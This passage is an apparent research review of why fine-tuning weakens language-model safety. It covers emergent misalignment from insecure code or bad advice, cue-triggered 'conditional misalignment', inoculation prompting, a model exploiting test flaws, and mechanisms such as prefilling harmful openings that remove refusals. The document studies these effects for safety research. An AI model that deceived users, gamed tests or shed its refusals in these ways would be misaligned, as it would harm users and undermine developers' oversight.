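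Ordinary reasoning datasets combine too many features to show which one causes a safety regression. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses 10,000 examples in which about 55% of the content is maths and the average answer is 2,408 tokens long. The researchers also trained on a comparison dataset, but they caution that the two differ in source and in the tags around the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of maths or answer length.

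### Good and bad answers to the same questions

Harmfulness is easier to vary than topic, because the same question can have a good answer and a bad one. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each version of the data with three seeds and tested the resulting models on 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

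Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. The wrong and correct sets used the same questions, so neither the topic nor fine-tuning on advice can explain the difference. This is much stronger evidence about the effect of harmful content than Pandey and colleagues' comparison of six unrelated datasets, though it concerns a different outcome.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, but the scoring may explain some of the gap. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Paulo and colleagues ranked bad advice by influence and found a lot of absurd advice near the top.

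Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't be just a side effect of unlearning refusal.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can also make a model less safe. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and built two datasets, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The difference between the two fits the earlier results, but the harm from the upvoted answers doesn't. One possible explanation is that human answers are less familiar to the model than answers written by GPT-4o. The comparison also isolates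 correctness less well, because votes reflect tone, effort and length too.

Emergent misalignment doesn't require harmful content either. Other researchers have produced it by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured misalignment and refusals side by side. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code, for example, got no credit or blame for requests about malware. For a behaviour that occurred at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is

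(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4 because it is 40% of the largest possible rise. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, dangerous content | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | −4.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | −2.8 points |
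| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | −1.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 points |

The two Gemma 3 models became clearly more misaligned while refusing slightly more often, so misalignment can rise without a general loss of refusals. Refusals of some behaviours may have changed more than the last column shows, because it seems to average over all the behaviours, including factual questions that nobody expects a model to refuse. In Ministral, answers with dangerous content rose by 64% of the maximum possible increase, so refusals of dangerous requests may have fallen by much more than 6 points.

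Twelve of the 13 datasets had a control that paired the same prompts with good answers, and models trained on these controls showed almost no shift. This supports the finding that bad answers cause the misalignment. It doesn't show that benign data can remove refusals without causing misalignment, because dangerous content counts toward the shift, and the control models produced hardly any. The training was gentle, with a learning rate one-twentieth of the one in Cao and colleagues' main experiments. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each combination.

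None of these experiments separates the effect of toxic language from that of compliance with harmful requests. Most harmful datasets contain both, since their responses give help that the model should refuse and sometimes use offensive words. Toxic language is not necessary for either outcome. The ten "obedient assistant" examples of Qi and colleagues contained none and still removed most refusals, and subtly wrong advice reads like ordinary advice. *DataShield* starts from the hypothesis that benign fine-tuning weakens safety mainly by making a model more compliant in general, which would make toxic wording fairly unimportant.

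No published experiment appears to test directly whether toxic language in fine-tuning data weakens refusals. A simple test would fine-tune one copy of a model on polite answers and another on rude answers to the same harmless questions, with the same advice in both. If the rude answers made the model's replies more toxic but didn't raise its attack success rate (ASR), toxicity would affect only how the model speaks. The existing evidence can't rule out a separate effect on refusals.

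### Answers written by the model itself

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the safety regression comes from new material or from fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers, using the same questions and settings as in their other runs.

Most of the damage disappeared when the model was trained on its own answers to Dolly. After one pass, it was slightly safer than at the start, and after further passes it was slightly less safe. The questions alone therefore can't have caused the damage, and neither can LoRA, the reduced numerical precision or the number of updates.

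Many features of the answers changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of them does the harm. There is also a mathematical reason to expect little damage from a model's own answers, whatever they contain. If the model samples answer *a* to question *u* with probability p(*a* | *u*; *θ*), the average gradient of the log probability is

Σₐ p(*a* | *u*; *θ*) ∇log p(*a* | *u*; *θ*) = Σₐ ∇p(*a* | *u*; *θ*) = ∇1 = 0

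The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel.

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and that one weight controls the balance between them. Training on a "yes" raises that weight by 0.2, and training on a "no" lowers it by 0.8. If the model is trained on its own answers, the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If it is trained on answers written by people who say "yes" only half the time, the average change is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, and the weight would fall steadily.

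The cancellation is exact only for the first update and for answers sampled without changes. Real training also moves the weights randomly, which may be why some damage remained. Still, training a model on its own answers is close to not training it at all. The same number of updates can move the weights different distances, and Kim and colleagues found that moving them far enough in random directions also removes refusals.

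Unlike length, novelty depends on the model as well as the dataset, and the same answer can be familiar to one model and strange to another. Almost any unusual feature makes an answer less familiar, so an effect attributed to a style such as legal language or Shakespearean English might be due to novelty, or vice versa.

To separate them, researchers could compare outside answers that give the model equal loss but differ in style or content. They could also train on familiar answers until the weights had moved as far as they do with unfamiliar ones. If the model still refused harmful requests, the direction of the weight change would matter more than its size.

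Unfamiliar answers can make a model too compliant when they appear in ordinary data, but in safety data they may make it too cautious. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse certain requests. When they replaced answers from outside sources with checked answers from the target model, the rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests fell from 15.20% to 5.20%. Training with the model's own answers had fewer side effects for both kinds of data, although the checking may have helped too.

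### Insecure code with and without a stated purpose

The best-known experiment on stated intent comes from Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They used three datasets of programming tasks. In the "insecure" set, users ask for ordinary code and the assistant gives them code with security holes without telling them. The "secure" set pairs the same requests with safe code. In the "educational" set, the assistant writes the same insecure code as in the first set, but the user has asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class.

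The insecure set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but the secure and educational sets didn't, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, the secure and educational sets again gave rates of misaligned answers near zero on the usual test questions.

The insecure and educational sets allow an unusually clean comparison because their answers are identical. No model rewrote them, so they can't differ in length, format or fluency. Insecure code alone doesn't appear to be enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational purpose matters because it gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the code.

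However, the user's message changes in two ways, by giving a good reason and by openly asking for insecure code. The assistant deceives the user in the first set but does what the user wants in the second. A third version where users ask for insecure code without giving a reason would help separate the effects of the two changes. The request also makes the insecure answer less surprising, so training on that answer may change the model less, as in the experiment with self-written answers.

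Other researchers used the same principle to develop a remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for or explains the bad behaviour, then remove it when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This greatly reduced the misalignment in all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, even when prompted without that sentence.

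A plausible explanation is that the instruction already makes bad answers likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the narrow behaviour survives, unless the instruction accounts only for the broader malice. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar.

Another paper with the same main title, by Wichers and colleagues (2025), describes some limits of the method. Developers have to know what the bad behaviour is before they can write an instruction for it. An instruction that brings out the behaviour in the original model often works well, but two instructions that bring it out equally can give very different results. Early experiments also suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. When told to exploit flaws in its tests, one model trained with such an instruction did so more often than a model trained without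 one.

The first limit is serious when the concern is lost refusals. A harmless answer about household budgeting contains no bad behaviour to name, so it isn't obvious what to write in the instruction. The inoculation experiments described here don't test whether the method preserves refusals after benign fine-tuning.

For refusals, the closest experiment on intent is again by López-Ávila and colleagues. They wrote pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request for targeted political manipulation and a factual question about the same election. Training on such pairs cut wrongful refusals from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model could evidently learn to respond to the user's intent as well as the topic. However, the experiment tested how to teach refusals rather than how fine-tuning removes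 them.

### Cues that bring misalignment back

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that several of these reassuring results depend on how researchers ask the test questions. They use the term conditional misalignment for cases where a model answers standard questions normally but gives misaligned answers when the prompt resembles its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which four-fifths were ordinary and one-fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

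They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, misalignment rates on standard questions were below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They then added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as Python text.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o with Python prompt | GPT-4.1 with Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
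| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Diluting the bad data almost eliminated misalignment on the standard test. But when the cue was present, reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely lowered GPT-4o's rate of misalignment.

Further training on good data worked better. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had found that about 200 benign examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code caused. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000, and GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt. That is about ten times the rate without the prompt, but still low.

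The educational dataset provides the most direct evidence about stated intent. When a test prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on educational insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt, so its wording alone didn't cause the misaligned answers.

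Giving a good reason for insecure code doesn't always make it harmless to train on. In GPT-4.1, the reason seems to restrict the misalignment to prompts that resemble the training examples. The contrast between secure and insecure code still holds in this test, but the contrast between good and bad reasons is weaker than it first looked.

Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers under innocent instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and a model trained on secure code didn't do this.

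In a more extreme case, the training data mixed 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the question included a formatting instruction from the training data. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. When the test included the training instruction, the rate was close to 100% in the models where inoculation had worked. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

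*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem when the cue is an invented word. Models often still gave misaligned answers when the instruction was negated or the word was replaced with ordinary synonyms, although the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

Familiar answers also reduce emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test repeated the training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time if another model had written the training data, and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written it. In two other models, such cues had a larger effect when the model assigned the training answers a lower probability. Novelty may therefore contribute to both outcomes, but the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from training answers that were already bad.

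Fine-tuned models also refuse less often when prompts resemble the training data. Lyu and colleagues found the highest attack success rate when the test used the training template, and Xiao and colleagues found that the rate rose most on requests in the style of the training data. Finding no problems on standard questions is therefore weak evidence of safety for either outcome unless researchers also test prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

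### The same content as advice and as code

Insecure code usually causes less emergent misalignment than bad medical or financial advice. This could be because bad advice is more harmful or because the two differ in format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested the effect of format by converting datasets from one format to the other.

The researchers turned bad medical advice into small programs. In one example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly says that the user must wait at least six months before donating. In the code version, the assistant completes a function that applies the same false rule. The researchers also turned the unpopular tastes into code, and they turned insecure code into spoken-style programming advice.

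The code version caused less misalignment in every model and dataset tested. The average drop was 52.5%, so the form of the data accounts for a large part of the difference between code and advice.

The meaning may have changed slightly, however. In one published conversion of insecure code, the advice version includes a remark that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness", while the code version has the flaw but no such remark. Openly dismissing a security problem could plausibly teach a model more about bad intentions than an error left unmentioned.

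The test could also detect misalignment more easily in models trained on advice than in models trained on code. The standard questions ask for opinions and suggestions, so they are much more like the advice data. A model trained on code may reply to them with code, which the judge used by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues doesn't count as misaligned. They give this as one likely reason why insecure code scored lower for misalignment in their experiments.

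Other results from Li, Dai and colleagues support the idea that resemblance to the training data matters. They measured how close 822 real user prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's hidden states. After training, closer prompts generally produced more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the best layer for each model. Paulo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models trained on bad career advice. These models were usually most misaligned on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) links similarity in hidden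 states to the cues that undo inoculation.

Resemblance between the training data and the test questions would explain why insecure code seems to do fairly little damage on standard questions and much more when the prompt asks for Python. The August finding may therefore mean that advice data misaligns models more on advice questions, rather than in general. Researchers could check this by training models on each format and testing every model on both kinds of question. If code training did more damage on code-like questions, much of code's apparent mildness would come from the choice of test. The advice format would be more harmful in itself if it did more damage on both kinds.

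This comparison measured misaligned answers, so developers can't use it to judge which format is safer for refusals. Li, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Python answers weakened Llama-3-8B's refusals less than fine-tuning on medical text, but the two datasets also differed in topic and wording. To isolate the effect of format on refusals, researchers would need to fine-tune one model on harmless advice and another on harmless code with the same content, then test both models with harmful requests in each format.

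## What internal mechanisms imply about damaging data

Researchers have linked lost refusals to lists, maths, unfamiliar wording and direct compliance in fine-tuning data. These seemingly unrelated features may all weaken refusals through the same change inside the model. If so, researchers could check how strongly a new dataset causes that change instead of testing each surface feature separately.

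Cao and colleagues looked for such a change in their 138 fine-tuned models. On each original chat model they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's hidden state whether a request is harmful. They applied this probe, without refitting it, to every fine-tuned version of the model. The table gives the median amount of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests that remained, where 1 means no change.

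| Where the probe reads the hidden state | Models that kept refusals | Models with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

After fine-tuning, the models' internal states at the end of a request still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as before, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. The separation shrank just before the answer, where the model computes the first token of its reply. The more harmful compliance rose, the less separation remained there (rank correlation −0.87). This pattern held regardless of which dataset caused the damage. The GSM8K runs that weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B had the lowest separation of all the LoRA runs.

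This is good evidence that fine-tuning on different datasets leaves models in a similar internal state, but that state may be a by-product of the damage. A model that now starts its answer with "1." instead of "I can't" will have a different hidden state just before the answer, whatever caused the switch. Cao and colleagues also tried a probe for whether the request was long, which is unrelated to harm. Its separation fell too, to 0.72 in models that kept refusals and 0.58 in the others, so the changes that fine-tuning makes at this position are not specific to harm.

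The timing doesn't settle the question either, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, about 90% of the eventual fall in separation had occurred after 25 of the 200 updates, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its final 22 points. But these models always chose the most likely next token, so a refusal could become much less likely without changing the output until another opening became more likely.

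### The first few tokens of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* is the oldest of the detailed accounts. In it, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time.

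*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training might concentrate on the first tokens of a reply. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the gradient on that token's score is 1 − *p*. Once a reply has started with "I cannot", even a base model can predict much of the rest, so training has less to change. The paper's proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but the measured probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, which leaves half of the maximum gradient. The effect is therefore probably a tendency rather than a sharp cutoff.

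The safety training also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at positions 20 to 100 of a reply, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training.

The account implies that the damage done by benign data depends partly on how the training answers begin. Llama-2-7b-Chat has learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the responses in many datasets start with the answer itself. The model assigns these openings low probability, so training on them produces large gradients. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disrupt the openings of refusals. If so, a list that begins with "1.", a bare calculation and a direct answer would all do damage for the same reason.

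The speed of the damage is consistent with this. The chat model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after only ten updates on SAMSum, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. The gradients on the first tokens were largest at the start of fine-tuning.

The researchers then tested the idea by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. Their method multiplies the usual gradient at position *t* by

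*w*ₜ = 2 / (1 + (*p*_new / *p*_old)^*β*ₜ)

where *p*_old and *p*_new are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to the training token. Suppose that a token has become ten times as likely. With *β* = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, *w* is 0.02 and learning at that position nearly stops. With *β* = 0.1, which they used after the fifth, *w* is 0.89 and learning continues almost normally.

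With this constraint, the ASR after training on SAMSum was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed. A weak constraint on every token didn't protect the model, and a strong one on every token stopped it from learning the task. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed mechanism and the damage nearly disappeared. However, the first tokens also have the largest gradients, so constraining them may just have kept the weights closer to where they started. A fairer control would constrain later tokens enough to reduce the weights' total movement by the same amount.

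In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) intervened on particular words instead. They found the 50 tokens whose probability differed most between a safety-trained Qwen model and its base version, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely cut the ASR on a set of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. Forbidding them raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so most of the safe replies didn't depend on those words. The researchers also found that the model's confidence in these tokens fell along with its safety during fine-tuning, but this was a correlation, and the fine-tuning data included harmful examples.

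The first-tokens account has the most difficulty explaining the GSM8K results. GSM8K solutions also start without a friendly opening, yet when Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on them, its ASR rose only to 3.3%. In Gemma, none of the three benign datasets raised the ASR by much more than a percentage point. An unfamiliar opening may contribute to the damage, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause it alone.

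### Drift towards a dangerous direction

Wang and colleagues, who developed the SQSD score, followed the weights during training instead of the words of the reply. They used the score's danger direction, *V*, which points towards a copy trained on unsafe answers. Pushing the original model along *V* made it steadily less safe. At each update *t* of a benign run, they measured the projection

*p*(*t*) = (*θ*ₜ − *θ*₀) · *V* / |*V*|

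which is how far the weights have moved in that direction since the start.

While Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the projection rose quickly from 0 to about 6, but a safety score from a separate model fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, yet the safety score collapsed to below 1. The researchers conclude that a model can drift somewhat before it loses its safety. The projection rose in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. The late collapse was less consistent, as Llama 3.1's safety score declined more evenly on Alpaca.

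The collapse came late in a run of about 6,250 updates at a very low learning rate, whereas most of the damage in the SAMSum run came in the first ten updates at a higher rate. Both results could fit a threshold in how far the model moves during fine-tuning, which it reaches sooner with larger steps. But a late collapse is weak evidence for any particular mechanism because, as with Cao and colleagues' models, always choosing the most likely token could make a gradual change look sudden.

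The growing projection onto *V* is also less informative than it looks, because it grows with total movement if the weights keep moving at a fixed angle to *V*. Some overlap with *V* is likely anyway, since the unsafe copy learned to imitate written answers, as a model does when it trains on Dolly. The safety direction came from preference training, which may partly explain why the projection onto it stayed near zero.

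A useful control would be a third direction, taken from fine-tuning on harmless answers that don't weaken refusals. If benign training moved the weights as far along that direction as along *V*, much of the drift towards *V* would be ordinary learning. The pushing experiment shows that moving far enough along *V* causes harm, but Kim and colleagues found that random noise in the weights can also remove refusals.

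### How curvature could bend harmless updates

A puzzle for any account of this kind is why training on unrelated data should move the weights in a dangerous direction at all. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical answer. They first approximate the loss of safety after a small change in weights Δ*θ* as

½ Δ*θ*ᵀ *F* Δ*θ*

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how fast the probabilities of safe answers change in each direction. They assume that only a few directions matter much. In a model with 3 billion weights and ten such directions, a random update would have only about one part in 300 million of its squared length in them. If fine-tuning updates were random, safety would be in little danger.

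The next assumption is that the fine-tuning gradient *g* does start almost perpendicular to the safety-relevant directions. But gradients change as the weights move. After training for a short time *t*, the total movement is approximately

Δ*θ* ≈ −*t* *g* + ½ *t*² *H* *g*

where *H* describes the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. The first term avoids the safety-relevant directions, but the second may not.

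Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and only *y* affects safety. Let the fine-tuning loss be −*x* − *cxy*. At the starting point, where both are zero, changing *y* has no effect on this loss, so training moves only *x*. Once *x* has grown, raising *y* also lowers the loss, so training starts to move *y* as well. For small *t*,

*x* ≈ *t* and *y* ≈ *ct*²/2

If the safety loss is ½*λy*², it grows as *λc*²*t*⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16, which would make the damage seem to appear suddenly.

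This is also why the researchers think similarity between datasets can't fully explain the damage. Measuring similarity at the start of training can capture the first term but not the second, so two datasets that look equally unrelated to safety could bend the updates by very different amounts. The researchers cite earlier findings that similar tasks can affect safety very differently, and that ordinary datasets contain small subsets that do a lot of damage. The second finding is weaker support, because He and colleagues found those subsets by comparing gradients at the start of training, which is what the first term measures.

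The proof assumes that the original model already behaves exactly as its developers want, although the researchers say weaker conditions are enough. It also assumes smooth losses, tiny steps and a short period of training. If the starting gradient has a small overlap *ε* with the safety-relevant directions, and curvature pushes towards them with strength *γ*, the proof guarantees movement of at least about *γt*²/2 − *εt* after training for time *t*. This bound is positive only once *t* exceeds 2*ε*/*γ*, by which time the approximation may no longer hold. The paper's claim that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable" therefore applies only to models and datasets that meet these conditions.

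The experiments support some of the assumptions but don't test whether updates bend toward safety-relevant directions during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues confirmed that *F* has a few dominant directions. They then calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀ*F*ΔW, from the change in each weight matrix after fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated more damaging datasets from less damaging ones, though it failed on the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method ranks as riskiest. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to damage. Because it is calculated from the finished weights, the score would be just as high if the updates had moved directly toward the safety-relevant directions from the start. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the curvature term because they thought it would take too much computation.

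The drift that Wang and colleagues measured doesn't look much like bending either. Their projection rose quickly and then slowed, whereas the geometric account predicts a slow start followed by acceleration. This is only weak evidence against that account, because *V* isn't the same as the directions in *F*, and a falling learning rate could also slow the drift.

### From recognising harm to refusing

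Guo and colleagues (September 2026) argue that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until its attack success rate on a standard test was 0%, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples.

| Extra safety training | ASR, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 256 examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
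| 10,000 examples | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Preference training | 0% → 67.0% | not reported |

Other learned skills declined much less. In separate runs, a model first trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and one first trained on news articles fell from 46.2 to 39.8 on a memory test. The MMLU losses were still substantial. Guessing gives 25%, so the two models lost about a third and two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. With LoRA, MMLU didn't fall and the ASR rose only to 24.5% and 11.0%. Part of the large effect therefore reflects a harsh training procedure that damaged the model more generally.

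Guo and colleagues concluded that the problem was in the last layers. They copied the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the reply begins, and recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the model computes the first token directly from that state. Copying it should restore the first token almost regardless of which layers were damaged. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues studied, the change just before the answer was already visible halfway through the layers.

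They also found that the curvature of the refusal loss in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They take this as a sign that the route had become fragile. But they estimated curvature from squared gradients, which grow when refusals become less likely. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.90 to 0.67, 1 − *p* rises from 0.10 to 0.33 and its square rises about elevenfold. The extra curvature could therefore result from lost refusals rather than cause them, although this doesn't explain why curvature fell in the middle layers.

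The better evidence for a broken route is how easily refusals return. After a model was trained on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought its ASR back to 0%. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase cut the ASR of the first model in the table from 85.7% to 34.9%. This second result doesn't show that the earlier safety training survived, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got a similar effect in base models with no safety training.

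*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, and the hidden states at those tokens indicated harm more clearly the longer the reply had gone on. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that finding local components for refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

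### Telling the accounts apart

The four accounts could all be partly right. For example, a large update to the first tokens could also be a drift in a dangerous direction that mostly affects the last layers. But the accounts lead to different expectations about damaging data, some of which are inferences from the accounts rather than claims by the researchers.

| Account | Should matter | Should matter little |
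|---|---|---|
| First tokens | An opening the model wouldn't normally use | The content after the opening |
| Parameter drift | Answers that the unsafe copy finds more likely than the original model does | Where in the answer the relevant passage comes |
| Curvature | Data whose gradients turn towards safety-relevant directions during training | Similarity to safety data at the start |
| Safety routing | Unfamiliar answers that change the last layers a lot | Gradient similarity to harmful data |

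Guo and colleagues' retraining test only partly supports the last prediction, because the examples least similar to harmful data did less damage than random ones. The curvature account is the least useful for inspecting a dataset, because it doesn't identify any feature a person could recognise by reading the examples.

To test the first-tokens account, researchers could collect the original model's usual opening sentence for each prompt, then add it to the start of the training answers in one copy of the data and to the end in another. If only training on the first copy preserved refusals, even when both runs moved the weights equally far along the danger direction, the opening would matter more than total drift.

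To test for parameter drift, researchers could remove the part of every update that points along the danger direction. A control run would instead remove the part along a direction learned from harmless answers. The first run should preserve refusals much better, even if the model still learns new openings.

The curvature term may be easier to estimate than Springer and colleagues suggest. It needs only the gradient at the starting weights and again after a tiny step *h* along that gradient:

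*H* *g* ≈ [*g*(*θ* + *h* *g*) − *g*(*θ*)] / *h*

Rounding errors could be a problem, and researchers would still have to project the result onto the safety-relevant directions. They could then choose pairs of datasets with similar openings and the same starting overlap but different curvature terms. The geometric account predicts more damage from the dataset with the larger curvature term, while the other accounts give no clear reason to expect a difference.

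Researchers could test safety routing by freezing parts of the last few layers in one run and equally large parts of the middle layers in another, then training both to the same loss. If freezing the last layers preserved refusals no better than freezing the middle ones, changes to the last layers would be a poor explanation for the damage.

Even if such a test succeeded, researchers would need another experiment to show that lists, for example, do their damage through this mechanism. They would train on lists and on paraphrased paragraphs, each with and without the constraint on early tokens. Suppose ordinary training gives an ASR of 40% for lists and 20% for paragraphs. If a moderate constraint lowers these to 16% and 15%, the extra harm from lists probably depends on the first tokens. If it lowers them to 35% and 15%, lists must also act in some other way. The constraint can't be too strong,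 because if both rates fell to 2%, the gap would disappear whatever its cause. With the run-to-run variation that He and colleagues found, detecting a 20-point narrowing of the gap would take about six runs in each of the four groups. Unlike a mediation analysis of existing models, this experiment would directly change both the data feature and the supposed mechanism.
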